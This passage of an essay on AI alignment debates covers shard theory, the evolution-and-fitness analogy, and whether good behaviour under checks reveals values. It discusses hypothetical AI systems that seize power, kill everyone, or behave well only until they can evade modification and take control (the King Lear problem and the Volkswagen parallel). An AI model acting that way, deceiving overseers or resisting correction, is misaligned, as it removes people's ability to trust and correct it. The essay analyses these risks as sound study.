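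People also consider very few plans. Someone comparing three ways to spend a weekend is unlikely to come across one that exploits a serious flaw in her judgment. Turner sees this as a sensible use of limited time, and says a wise agent would also leave most possible plans unexamined. But a person couldn't examine them all even if she wanted to, so her moderation may partly reflect a limited imagination. A critic pointed out that considering only three plans isn't safe in itself, because safety also depends on how the agent came up with them.

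### Whether a more capable planner would keep them

In Turner's diamond story, an AI rewarded for approaching diamonds develops a strong diamond shard and weaker ones for things like games and human approval. It also comes to value power for its own sake, because power was useful in so many of its training tasks. The AI kills everyone, which Turner allows because the exercise only asks for diamonds. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a related problem in the reward functions people write or train, which often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means.

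Later the AI examines its own mind and notices that it sometimes stops to look at nearby diamonds and misses a chance to acquire a hundred more. Every major shard could get more of what it favors if the AI acted consistently, so the shards reach a bargain, which Turner calls a "values handshake", and merge into a stable utility function, a single rule for ranking outcomes in every situation.

This is a problem for the hope that context will keep values in check, because the context limits are gone by the end of Turner's story. Limits on how strongly each value can activate might survive. Turner imagines the AI setting such limits on its shards, and says he isn't describing a pure diamond maximizer. If the dog lover could edit her own mind, her concern for her family would be a reason to cap her love of dogs before it led her to build any kennels. But only the shards active at the time affect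 the decision, so if she did the editing alone in her study, her concern for her neighbors might have no influence. And in the diamond story the most aggressive diamond-seeking influences are already dominant, because training rewarded the AI for accepting risky gambles that offered more diamonds.

A critic of the story argued that the outcome of reflection depends heavily on how the agent settles its inner conflicts. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency could resolve it by caring more about people they cannot see or by caring less about the people in front of them. The stronger feeling does not always win. Someone who loves mocking their opponents but feels slightly uneasy about it may keep the unease and give up the mockery.

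Greater intelligence would help an agent carry out whatever it decided to do. Turner notes that an AI could inspect its own workings, keep backups, and test changes on a copy of itself, none of which people can do. But it could use these abilities to preserve an unlimited value as well as a limited one.

A more capable planner would also run into more cases that its concepts don't clearly cover, even if it had no wish to fool itself. In another critic's example, an AI that runs diamond factories finds a process that saves energy but leaves some impurities, and has to decide whether the product is still diamond. If it keeps looking for savings, it will keep finding borderline cases like this. The dog lover would face the same question if she found that she could keep far more dogs by breeding them to be tiny and permanently asleep. Turner replies that an agent acting from its values wants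 to avoid such errors. But the dog lover would first have to recognize the error, and she could check her plan only against her own idea of a dog.

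## The objection that humanity did not turn out aligned to evolution

People who love dogs get their idea of a dog from real dogs, but for almost all of human history nobody had any idea of inclusive genetic fitness, which is what natural selection was favoring. Biologists worked it out only in the twentieth century, and people who learn about it today rarely reorganize their lives around it. Several leading pessimists about AI think this is the most important fact about the origin of human values.

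### The argument from fitness

Over many generations, genes that helped their carriers reproduce became more common and others disappeared. Human ancestors wanted food, sex, company and healthy children, and under the conditions of the time, people who pursued these things left more descendants. Later generations became clever enough to change those conditions, for example by inventing contraception.

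Soares made this the central analogy of *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which warned of a sharp left turn. Apes couldn't reason about how eating or mating would spread their genes, so they did both by instinct. Humans can reason about it, but they still eat because food tastes good, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace that pleasure with a calculation. Soares expects an AI that behaved well in training to diverge from that training in the same way.

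Yudkowsky also argued in "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons for pessimism from the same year, that the link between human desires and fitness survived the invention of farming and broke much later, when a lot of new technology arrived in a short time. Anyone monitoring the process would have seen tens of thousands of years of apparent success first.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book. People evolved a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost none. The idea is older than the worry about sharp left turns. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* had described taste buds as an adaptation to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, though people now use them in a world of cheap chocolate. Evolutionary psychologists hold a similar view. Biologists used to model animals as if they were trying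 to maximize fitness, but in the late 1980s Leda Cosmides and John Tooby instead described them as having many separate adaptations, each suited to a particular problem such as finding food or a mate.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares uses some hypothetical offers to test the claim that people pursue fitness. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a calculating module that does more for your fitness than the enjoyment did, and to correct for any resulting loss of attractiveness to partners. In another, someone offers to kill you and turn your atoms into a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A being that cared only about fitness would consider the second offer about the best it could ever receive.

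In the discussion under Soares's post, Shoshannah Tekofsky disagreed that people fail these tests, saying she knows people who make all their major decisions according to the number and quality of their children. She considers humans mediocre fitness maximizers whose surroundings have changed too fast, and she expects selection to catch up by favoring people who want children for their own sake. Ben Pace replied that a woman has hundreds of thousands of eggs, and he suspects that with egg extraction and surrogates, many women could have 50 to 100 children and a few could have tens of thousands. Tekofsky answered that the social backlash would make this a poor strategy. That may be true, but people trying to maximize fitness would at least be tempted, and most people find the idea repellent. Thomas Kwa added that further rounds of selection might repair the mismatch in humans, but AI developers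 may not get further rounds.

Soares also defends a stronger claim, which he admits is more open to argument, that most parents would still love their children if the children moved their minds onto silicon and left their genes behind. Love of children and the spread of genes ordinarily go together, but technology could separate them. Soares argues that if an AI's goals included human welfare only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

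The human case is therefore also an existence proof for pessimists, since it shows that a process can select very hard for one thing and produce minds that pursue others. Like the optimists' proof, it doesn't show how common the outcome is. How much it tells us about AI is also disputed, in four replies.

### What the genome could reach

Pope replies that evolution could act on people's values only through the genome, which gave it little control over them. Selection also could not favor rewards that would make people value fitness itself, because no ancestor had the concept. Inborn rewards could only lead people to value things they could recognize, such as food, partners and children. It would be an enormous coincidence if the same rewards also made people devoted to fitness as soon as biologists defined it. Pope compares this to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can only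 choose the shape of the fuselage at takeoff and don't know where the airport is.

Fitness would have been hard to teach in any case. Differences in fitness only become clear over generations, so any reward for raising it would come too rarely to have much influence on a brain that learns within one lifetime.

AI developers have more control. Most of them use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a neural network's internal settings to improve its score. These changes act directly on the system that has the goals, with no genome in between. An AI will presumably also have a concept of human values while developers are still training it. So Pope thinks that people would have ended up indifferent to fitness even if AI training never caused inner misalignment, and that their indifference is almost no evidence about AI.

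James Payor replied that gradient descent also selects for results, regardless of how a system gets them. A network has no separate compartment of values for training to correct. Gradient descent keeps any small change that improves the score, and Payor expects the result to be a tangle that later training doesn't tidy up. As tentative evidence, he said that a finished language model is hard to retrain to fill a gap in the middle of a text, but that the skill is easy to teach if training includes it from the start.

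Payor also doubted that ancestral humans lacked a concept of fitness, since they surely thought about the number of their descendants and the power of their families. Pope accepted that they had related concepts and said this supports his account, because people today are more likely to value those things than fitness itself. This is a good answer, because people do care about their families and not about sperm banks, as his account predicts.

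His point about concepts is weaker evidence that AI will turn out well. A learner needs a concept of something before it can care about it, but it can easily have the concept without caring. Evaluation-child, the boy who cared only about how his mother would rate his plans, understood well what she meant by hard work. An AI that understands what people value might likewise use that understanding only to get good ratings.

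In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope also attributes the sudden rise in human abilities to culture. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes pass information to the next generation. Human culture removed this bottleneck by letting children start from what their parents had discovered, so abilities accumulated at the speed of learning rather than evolution. A neural network keeps what it has learned from one training step to the next, so AI has no similar bottleneck to remove.

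If Pope is right, there is less reason to expect a sudden leap in AI abilities from this particular cause, though other causes remain possible. The worry drawn from contraception doesn't depend on a sudden leap, because a gap between what an agent wants and what its training favored can do just as much damage if the agent's abilities grow slowly.

### Ten thousand times an ordinary ape

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks the pessimists have misread the result. Evolution favors genes that make many copies of themselves, and there are billions of humans. If the expected success of a typical great ape species counts as 1, he puts humanity's score above 10,000. He set out the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue with a critic who writes as TekhneMakre. Let *B* stand for what human brains pursue and *E* for genetic success:

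W[T] = opt(W[0], B), and E(W[T]) is large.

Here W[0] is the world about ten thousand years ago and W[T] is the world today. Over that time, human brains have pushed the world toward what they want, and the outcome scores extremely well on genetic success. Cannell concludes that any mismatch between B and E did little harm. He adds that if intelligent species often lost interest in reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of some that died out, even though none of those species could have been our ancestors.

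TekhneMakre objected that Cannell was using the wrong measure. Selection within a species favors genes that become more common *relative to their rivals*, whether or not the total number of copies increases. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5 percent more offspring than non-carriers, but also causes conflict that reduces everyone's offspring, by 20 percent once all members of the species carry it. Carriers always have more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads to the whole species. If the population was growing by 10 percent per generation before, each generation is now 1.10 × 1.05 × 0.80 = 0.924 times the size of the last, so the population shrinks by almost 8 percent per generation and the species may die out.

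By this measure, people pass up enormous opportunities. A man could father many more children by donating sperm, but few men are very interested. Cannell pointed out that a few have gone to great lengths to father many children this way, some committing serious crimes, and that evolution works through many variants, most of which fail. TekhneMakre granted the exceptions but said they are very rare. He also thinks it matters why someone has no children. A person who tried and failed may well have wanted what selection favored, while a person who used contraception probably wanted something else.

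His best objection is that humanity's large population is evidence that people are capable, but little evidence about whether they share evolution's "goal". An agent with almost any goal benefits from gaining power. People developed technology for their own reasons, and it made them powerful enough to become numerous. Similarly, if an AI ran a company brilliantly, its success would be good for the owners for a while, but it wouldn't show that the AI cared about them.

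TekhneMakre also expects the success to be temporary, since he and others hope to end the era in which life depends on DNA. Cannell called this circular, because it counts a predicted failure as evidence that failure is coming. TekhneMakre replied that people's present intentions are already evidence. That seems right, though few people have such plans and nobody knows whether they will succeed. Cannell can still say that the gap has not been catastrophic so far. He also notes that falling short of the maximum doesn't normally count as failure. Someone with 100 billion dollars hasn't failed at being rich because 100 trillion might be possible. Pessimists about AI predict that everyone will die, which is much worse than getting 1 percent of what was possible.

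Cannell's argument supports the claim about empowerment less than it appears to. He thinks humanity did well partly because it is a large population, in which individual deviations cancel out. A population can pursue something quite faithfully on average even if almost none of its members do. But deviations that people share don't cancel out. Nearly everyone enjoys sex for its own sake, and a larger population doesn't correct that. If most powerful AI systems were copies of one model, they would share nearly all of its faults.

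He also accepts that the comparison fails if the first very capable AI suddenly takes over the world, which would be like one medieval person taking over with powerful magic. He gives a 50 to 90 percent chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness, and he says the remaining risk of doom is still high. He considers such a takeover unlikely. But the claim about empowerment has to cover this case because it concerns an agent that nobody can check, and even the most optimistic reply leaves a 10 to 50 percent chance of failure here.

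### Whether selection had a target

By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had stopped using the word "misaligned" for humans and evolution. A person can have goals about the distant future, but evolution has no goals to betray. He proposed calling a learner *selection-misaligned* if a process selected it for one thing and it pursues another, and *values-misaligned* if it acts against the goals of an agent that made it. Humans are selection-misaligned with their evolutionary history. An AI could be misaligned with its developers in both senses.

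Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI and psychology, goes further and denies that evolution ever selected for fitness. He asks us to imagine a breeder who likes light-colored moths and has 100 moths, with 60 percent of their color genes being the light variety. The breeder lets the lightest-looking moths breed, along with some of the darker ones, and the light share rises to 67.5 percent in the next generation. We can calculate each variety's fitness from the number of copies it leaves. If each breeding moth contributes a hundred sperm or eggs, each light gene leaves 45 copies on average and each dark gene leaves 32.5. But the breeder was selecting for color, and fitness only measures how strongly he favored it.

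Natural selection can favor a trait at one time and its opposite at another, even though biologists use the word "fitness" in both cases. Most peppered moths in England were once pale. When soot blackened some industrial cities, dark moths became common there because they were better hidden from birds, and when the air cleared, pale moths took over again. Some bacteria go through a longer cycle. Making a poison and its antidote benefits them while their neighbors have no defense. Once all the survivors are immune, making the poison wastes energy, and once none of them make the poison, so does making the antidote. The population is then defenseless, and the cycle can start again.

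Sotala thinks people look far more aligned with evolution if we compare them with the particular traits it favored, such as wanting sex, caring for their children, enjoying stories and feeling jealous. People still have all of these traits. Wanting sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because a baby dies without years of care. Parents in many societies have limited their families by infanticide or neglect, so children have always competed with other priorities. In a 2022 survey, 22 percent of respondents neither had children nor wanted them, while the other 78 percent had children or wanted them. He concludes that if developers train an AI consistently toward one goal, it might hold to that goal more reliably than people hold to any of theirs.

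Defenders of the analogy answered that changes in moth color weren't arbitrary. Color changed when a different color helped moths survive, and one could just as well say that selection favored a single rule, "be dark on sooty trees and pale on clean ones". If we add a similar clause for every other situation, the rule amounts to maximizing fitness. The complete rule is far too complicated for a brain to hold, so animals evolved simpler desires that usually gave the same results. AI training has the same weakness, since it rewards whatever simple goal fits the situations that occur in training.

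They also rejected the comparison between infanticide and contraception. Pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy, so a mother who kills a newborn has already been through much of the danger and effort of having a child. Contraception avoids both, and birth rates have fallen below replacement level in many countries.

Soares had already granted that evolution can't want anything, but he doesn't find this reassuring. If people don't care what evolution "wanted", partly because there is no clear answer, then human wishes might be similarly unclear to an AI, and it might disregard them too.

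When questioned, Sotala distinguished two versions of the pessimists' argument. The weak version is that a desire keeps operating after conditions change, but may no longer have its original effect. He accepts this. The strong version is that the human record gives good reason to expect an AI to depart from its training until the original goal is unrecognizable. He rejects this, because we can still understand Homer's heroes and they would understand much about us. One critic replied that he had only ever meant the weak version, and that it was enough for the argument. He gave the example of smallpox. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, and then people quite suddenly did, out of the same curiosity, altruism and fear of death that humans had always had. Sotala answered that ancient people would have cheered the eradication of smallpox.

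They probably would have, and this is reassuring about people. But the weak version still shows that good behavior in training doesn't guarantee good behavior afterward. It doesn't by itself support a high probability of disaster, which requires a further reason to think the AI's original desires were the wrong ones.

### Survival as the measure

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, questions whether people have abandoned what selection favored. She notes that if people were loyal to their genes, they would use today's abundance to raise families of fifty children, but instead they use it to pamper dogs and furnish elegant sitting rooms. But she thinks natural selection in the broadest sense favors anything that comes into existence and persists, including ideas, tools and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. By that standard, she thinks humanity may do astonishingly well,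 since it has a fair chance of spreading to other galaxies and lasting an extremely long time. She also thinks there is a large chance that people will wreck this future.

One critic said this revives the discredited idea that selection acts for the good of the group. Natural selection will favor individuals who are driving their own group to extinction, as long as their share of the group keeps growing. Another worried that everything would count as a success under the broad definition. Every physical process eventually contributes to a cold, uniform universe, which will last longer than anything else, so every process would be aligned with "existence".

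A third, stronger reply is close to TekhneMakre's point about power. Surviving and spreading through the galaxy would help with almost any goal, so it isn't surprising that people want to do it, and an AI would have reasons to do the same whatever else it wanted. If Grace's standard is right, humans are good evidence that a trained AI will be very good at continuing to exist, which is what its developers fear.

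The same critic pointed out that a past record of rewards doesn't determine how to judge a new case. Suppose people replace their DNA with some artificial material and live on. This could count as a total failure, because every gene that selection ever favored was made of DNA, or as a complete success, because every such gene was also a pattern that copied itself. Both descriptions fit the record perfectly, and there is no fact about which one evolution "meant". Training data for an AI will also fit more than one goal, but in that case people intend one of the goals and will suffer if the AI learns another.

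### Why both sides can accept the same facts

Much of the debate is about which comparison to make, which the facts about contraception don't settle. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains produce motivation, reviews the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He tries to improve the analogy with evolution and finds reasons for both reassurance and concern. He also presents the opposite case, that an AI's good behavior will extend further than its abilities.

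One disagreement is about what corresponds to the trainer of an AI. Soares treats natural selection as the trainer and the human brain as its product. Pope treats a person's inborn rewards and surroundings as the trainer. Cannell compares evolution to the whole field of AI research. In his comparison, the genome corresponds to the short program that specifies a network and how it learns, and researchers keep and recombine the programs that work, as evolution does with genes. He expects the field as a whole to succeed about as well as evolution did with humanity.

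They also disagree about which outcome counts as alignment. If alignment means having the trainer's measure as a goal, almost all people fail. If it means scoring well on that measure so far, humanity passes by Cannell's count but not by TekhneMakre's. If it means still having the desires selection gave us, Sotala can say most people pass.

The last standard is close to what shard theorists mean when they say that values carry over to new situations. A couple who use contraception want sex and affection, as their ancestors did, and a new invention lets them have both without a pregnancy. They have fewer children because their values carried over. One defender of the fitness argument made the same point about AI. He fears that a system could have a strange desire from the beginning and be kind only because people can switch it off. He doesn't expect a system that loves people to develop such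 a desire later.

Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree that humanity does not pursue genetic fitness and that people's values are stable. The mismatch was bad only for the "aims" of evolution, and people are glad of it, though perhaps only because the values are their own. Pope's dog lover is in a similar position when she refuses the pleasure drug for her dogs' sake. With AI, however, people do the training and, like the dogs, depend on what the trained mind cares about. If an AI has come to care about people, they should hope that its values survive every increase in its power. But if it has come to care about something that merely went along with pleasing them, the same stability would be a disaster.

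This also limits which claims the fitness argument can refute. Contraception is no evidence that a kind person would turn cruel if she became very powerful, so the argument doesn't count against the claim that some human would be safe. It is a stronger objection to the claim that a similar training process would produce a safe AI, because that depends on whether developers can choose what a learner ends up valuing. Pope's reply gives real grounds for thinking developers can do better than evolution did, but evidence of how much better has to come from AI training rather than human prehistory.

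The two sides also differ on whether success so far predicts success after the next rise in capability. Yudkowsky's observation about timing suggests that it may not, since acting on human desires served fitness until people had the means to satisfy those desires without it. Byrnes traces part of this dispute to different assumptions about how much an AI will do on its own and how much people will supervise it. Optimists tend to picture developers checking and correcting the system's work as its abilities grow, while pessimists tend to picture a system that learns and acts by itself in situations its training never covered. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic, though he suggests some approaches that might work. Supervision would make the AI case different from the human one, because nobody was keeping people's behavior in line with fitness when they invented contraception. But it helps only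 while the supervisors can still understand what the system is doing and stop it.

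## The objection that human restraint reflects weakness

Supervision also restrains people. Almost everyone lives among others who could hit back, call the police, warn the neighbors or refuse to deal with them again. People mostly behave decently under these conditions. Optimists count this in favor of learned values, but critics suspect that much of the decency comes from the conditions.

The objection goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, then seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, and claims that both would soon act the same way. In 1751, David Hume made a related point by imagining rational creatures who live among people but are too weak ever to make anyone feel their resentment. He thought common humanity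 should lead us to treat them gently, but that no rule of justice would require it. He added that people already stand in this position toward animals.

Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, a page that collects remarks on the subject, quotes a version of this objection about AI. On this view, human friendliness is largely a means of cooperating with others of similar power, and it often breaks down in people who acquire a lot of power. An AI that faithfully copied human friendliness would become unfriendly as it grew stronger, even if nobody manipulated it and it never modified itself.

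### What good behavior under checks can reveal

Suppose a harmful act would bring someone a gain of 10. There is a 50 percent chance that others will find out and make them lose 30, so the expected penalty is 15. They may also have an inner aversion to harming people, which costs them something even if nobody ever finds out. They will go ahead if

gain − (chance of punishment × loss) − aversion > 0.

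Mark has an aversion worth 4, and Ruth has one worth 12.

| Chance of punishment | Mark | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 − 15 − 4 = −9, refrains | 10 − 15 − 12 = −17, refrains |
| 10% | 10 − 3 − 4 = +3, acts | 10 − 3 − 12 = −5, refrains |
| 0% | 10 − 0 − 4 = +6, acts | 10 − 0 − 12 = −2, refrains |

With a 50 percent chance of punishment, even somebody with no aversion would refrain, because the expected punishment of 15 is greater than the gain of 10. So good conduct under these checks doesn't help us tell people like Mark from people like Ruth. If half the population is like Mark, then after watching a stranger behave well a thousand times, you should still think there is a 50 percent chance that he is like Mark.

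Weaker checks would help an observer tell Mark and Ruth apart, because once the chance of punishment drops below 20 percent, Mark acts and Ruth doesn't. But Mark's choice depends on the risk he *believes* he is running. If he suspects that somebody has set up the opportunity to test him, he will behave.

Power can also raise the gain. If the harmful act were worth 15 instead of 10, Ruth would do it too when nobody could punish her, since she would still come out ahead by 3 (15 − 12). Someone who could seize a country might gain far more than 15. To stay safe, Ruth would need an aversion that grows with the harm, or one that no gain could outweigh. Some human aversions seem to work like this. For example, most parents wouldn't sell a child at any price. It is less clear how many people feel that way about harming strangers.

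### Power as an unfamiliar situation

The model assumes that Ruth's aversion stays the same when her circumstances change. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, doubts this. In 2018 he began arguing that people have "human safety problems", counterparts of the faults researchers worry about in AI. Machine learning systems often fail when their inputs differ from their training data (distributional shift), and he saw no reason to expect human values to do better, since people have tested them in only a narrow range of situations. Even an AI that sincerely wanted to help could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, and their values might then give essentially random answers.

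Wei Dai used to think of human values as something like software with bugs in rare cases. He came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, and badly in the situations all around it.

One of his examples is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures who seem to be sentient. Is it acceptable to switch the game off? Does it matter whether you save it first, whether you ever intend to resume it, or whether identical creatures are living in another copy? Nobody's upbringing prepared them for these questions, and leaving the game running isn't automatically the safe choice, because it may use resources that could do more good elsewhere. A person with total power might face such questions every day, and nobody could overrule their decisions.

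Glaucon worried that people don't really care about others, whereas Wei Dai's worry applies to people who do. Ruth could keep her full aversion to harming people and still do terrible things because she misjudged what counts as harm or who counts as a person.

One critic replied that explicit reasoning lets people notice when their gut reactions no longer apply, and that it has already worked in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in. Another thought gut reactions were the better protection, because someone whose grand theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people may stop when it feels wrong. Wei Dai answered that intuition and reasoning can check each other but sometimes fail together, as in Nazism and cults.

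Nobody knows how small the safe region is. People have moved from villages to cities of millions without their values becoming random, which suggests the region isn't tiny. But that change took generations, and the people who moved still had neighbors who could object.

### The King Lear problem

Watching how someone behaves without power can't show how they would use it. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who leaves his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him and discovers their contempt as soon as they rule. AI developers face the same problem when they decide which systems to modify, shut down or release, because an AI that wants to avoid being modified has a reason to behave well until it has a real chance to take control.

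Cold Takes treats this as perhaps the most inconvenient distributional shift possible, because gaining the ability to defeat humanity may itself cause the AI's behavior to change. The Volkswagen scandal is a partial parallel. The company programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Regulators can also test a car on the road, but nobody should test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to disempower humanity.

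Goneril and Regan lied to Lear, but the restraint model doesn't require a lie. Mark may sincerely believe that he would never hurt anyone, since he has never been in a position to gain from it. Lear also makes the opposite mistake when he disinherits Cordelia, the daughter who loves him, because she refuses to flatter him. People who hand out power according to how candidates behave in front of them can turn away the one they should have chosen.

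### Whether a copy of a person would be safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by the computer scientists Cohen and Hutter (2025), draws a much more hopeful conclusion from human behavior. It considers an imitation learner, an AI that learns to predict what a person would do in a given situation and then does it. Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. Taking over the world and letting everyone die would therefore both be terrible imitations of human behavior, and an advanced imitator should imitate people well.

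They then rebut six arguments that such a system would be dangerous anyway. One is that the system would detect that "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler rule than "achieve it the way a person would", and that the optimal way to achieve most goals is to take over the world first. Cohen and Hutter answer that even very thorough human effort, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of success, and a system capable of a takeover could distinguish the two.

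Another of the six is about an AI that comes to believe it is the main character in a story about a superintelligence, and so continues the story to its catastrophic end. They answer that the AI would be imitating a human author, and human authors don't know how to take over the real world, so the plans they write for their characters wouldn't work.

This is a good answer, but it makes the AI safe by making it incapable. A critic who agreed with the paper's conclusion saw the same weakness in its main argument. He said there are no data on what a person with total dominion would do, because no human has ever been able to control all of humanity. He thought imitators would probably be safe, but mainly because he doubted that imitation would give them godlike abilities.

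A defender of the paper replied that few people want that much power. Someone who suddenly received 10 million dollars, the defender argued, would invest it and enjoy life rather than take big risks to turn it into 10 trillion. People also tend to gain power gradually, so a good imitator would do the same. The critic answered that people gain power gradually because they can't gain it faster. He would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people who could get and spend the 10 trillion would take it without anyone's consent, though neither he nor the defender had a way to check their claims.

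This exchange weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction. Even the worst tyrants have usually wanted subjects. In the model's terms, a person might be extremely averse to killing everyone but only slightly averse to ruling everyone by force. A copy of that person would probably leave survivors, but it would fail the minimal standard of safety, which also excludes subjugation.

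The argument also covers only systems that purely imitate. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models as reinforcement learners that are penalized for straying from a purely predictive model. The less probable an action is under the predictive model, the larger the penalty. If the model gives a one-in-a-billion chance that a person would do something, the penalty is the natural logarithm of a billion, or about 20.7. But in an unprecedented situation, a careful predictive model has to assign less extreme probabilities. If it puts the chance at one in a thousand, the penalty is only 6.9. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such a penalty may not control an advanced agent. The penalty is weakest in unfamiliar situations, where Wei Dai also expects human values to be least reliable.

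### Small amounts of unchecked power

Economists give people a little unchecked power in an experiment called the *dictator game*. One player receives some money and decides how much to share with an anonymous stranger, who has no say. In a 2011 meta-analysis of more than a hundred of these experiments, Christoph Engel found that dictators gave away about 28 percent of the money on average. About 36 percent of dictators gave nothing, 17 percent split the money equally, and 5 percent gave it all away.

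So most people gave something to a stranger who couldn't reward or punish them. But the game measures generosity more than restraint, because a dictator who keeps everything hasn't taken anything from the other player.

John List modified the dictator game in 2007. He gave both players 5 dollars and gave the dictator 5 more. When the dictators could only give, 71 percent did. When they could also take a dollar from the other player, 35 percent gave. When they could take all 5 dollars, only 10 percent gave anything and more than 40 percent took all 5. Nicholas Bardsley likewise found in 2008 that adding an option to take could lead players to take money instead of giving it. He suspected that much of the giving in ordinary dictator games was an artifact, because the players could see that the experiment was about giving and did what seemed to be expected.

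In another of List's versions, both players first earned their money by working. The dictators could still take a stranger's earnings without penalty, but about two thirds of them neither gave nor took. This is better evidence of inner restraint than the ordinary game provides.

Even so, the experimenters were recording every choice. In 2013, Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer tried to remove the influence of being observed by approaching people at bus stops in Las Vegas and giving them casino chips, which they could share with someone standing nearby. None of the people who thought this was an ordinary encounter shared any.

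Another field experiment found the opposite. Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other places in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner of 40 percent of the wallets that held no money and 51 percent of those that held about 13 dollars. In three countries the researchers also tried about 94 dollars, and the share rose to 72 percent. If only fear of punishment held people back, they should have kept the fuller wallets more often. The employees' aversion to stealing seems to have grown with the amount at stake, as Ruth's would have to.

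The dictators in these experiments had power over only a few dollars for a few minutes, and then went back to a world where other people could punish them.

### Rulers

King Leopold II of Belgium is a rare example of one person who ruled both with and without a parliament to check him. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who had to work with parliament, and during his reign the country restricted child labor and gave far more men the vote. From 1885 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, where he answered to no parliament. His agents took hostages to force villagers to gather rubber, and soldiers cut off people's hands. Historians estimate that millions died, though there are no reliable population figures. He gave up the colony in 1908 after an international campaign against him.

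The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors use this contrast to argue that institutions shape a ruler's conduct more than character does. Another possible explanation is that Leopold, who never visited the Congo, cared about Belgians but very little about Africans. If so, parliament wasn't the only reason he treated Belgians better. But an observer still could have learned almost nothing from his behavior in Belgium about how he would treat people he didn't care about.

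Not everyone with absolute power clings to it. The Roman emperor Diocletian retired in 305 and grew vegetables. Jigme Singye Wangchuck, king of Bhutan, pressed democracy on his often reluctant subjects and abdicated in 2006. But a person without a great appetite for power can still do a lot of harm with it. Diocletian began Rome's harshest persecution of Christians two years before he retired, and about 100,000 ethnic Nepalis fled Bhutan or were driven out while Wangchuck ruled.

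The Indian emperor Ashoka may be a better case for the optimists, because he was ashamed of using his power even when it was at its height. He conquered Kalinga in the third century BC, and in a later inscription he expressed remorse for the 100,000 people killed there and the many more deported. He told his descendants not to seek further conquests. But he kept Kalinga, and in the same inscription he warned the forest peoples that he could still punish them.

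None of these rulers was unchecked. The criminologist Manuel Eisner (2011) studied 1,513 European monarchs who reigned between 600 and 1800 and found that about 22 percent died violently, including 15 percent who were murdered. The danger presumably restrained some of them, but it also gave them a reason to kill potential rivals. Some of the cruelty of absolute rulers therefore came from insecurity, and a ruler with nothing to fear would have less reason to be cruel.

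### Conquerors

Colonial conquest is in some ways closer to what people fear from AI, because the conquerors often had an overwhelming advantage over people outside their own society. Hume wrote that superior strength had tempted Europeans to throw off the restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in their treatment of native peoples.

In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and fewer than 200 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. He paid them a room full of gold as ransom, but they killed him in 1533, partly because they had heard that an army was coming to free him. Atahualpa could no longer make them keep their side of the bargain. A decade later the Spanish crown passed the New Laws, which limited the colonists' control over indigenous labor. Colonists in Peru rebelled, the crown withdrew a central provision, and the rebels killed the viceroy.

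Europeans weren't the only people who behaved this way. In 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes landed on the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, where perhaps 1,700 Moriori lived. The Moriori had an old law against killing. Some of the younger men wanted to fight, but the elders held that the law was a moral obligation, not just a convenient rule, and the Moriori decided to keep the peace. The newcomers killed hundreds and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only about 100 Moriori were left.

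These cases are strong evidence that people who learn their values in an ordinary society don't reliably apply them to everyone they can overpower. Many of the conquerors had grown up in communities with laws, families and religious teaching about mercy. But their upbringing hadn't clearly taught them to apply their values to the people they met, and the profits were large.

### How people come to hold power

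Absolute rulers and conquerors are not a random sample of humanity. Suppose one person in ten would badly abuse absolute power, and that such people are nine times as likely as others to win it, because they want it more and will do more to get it. In a population of 100, the 10 potential abusers would together be as likely to win power as the other 90 people (10 × 9 = 90 × 1). Half of all rulers would then be abusers, although nine tenths of the population would have ruled decently.

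Hereditary monarchs are somewhat better evidence, since most of them inherited power without having to seek it. They are still unrepresentative, because they grew up at court and some had to fight their relatives for the throne. Participants in dictator games didn't seek power either, and many took a stranger's money. Holding power may also change people, though psychologists disagree about how much.

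This selection effect helps the claim that most humans would be safe, because it means the historical record makes humanity look worse than it is. Selection is less reassuring for AI. Developers also keep the systems that behave well and retrain or discard the others. If they can observe only behavior under strong checks, they cannot favor Ruth over Mark, and a system that is good at working out what its overseers want may do better than either.

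### Restraint that outlasts the checks

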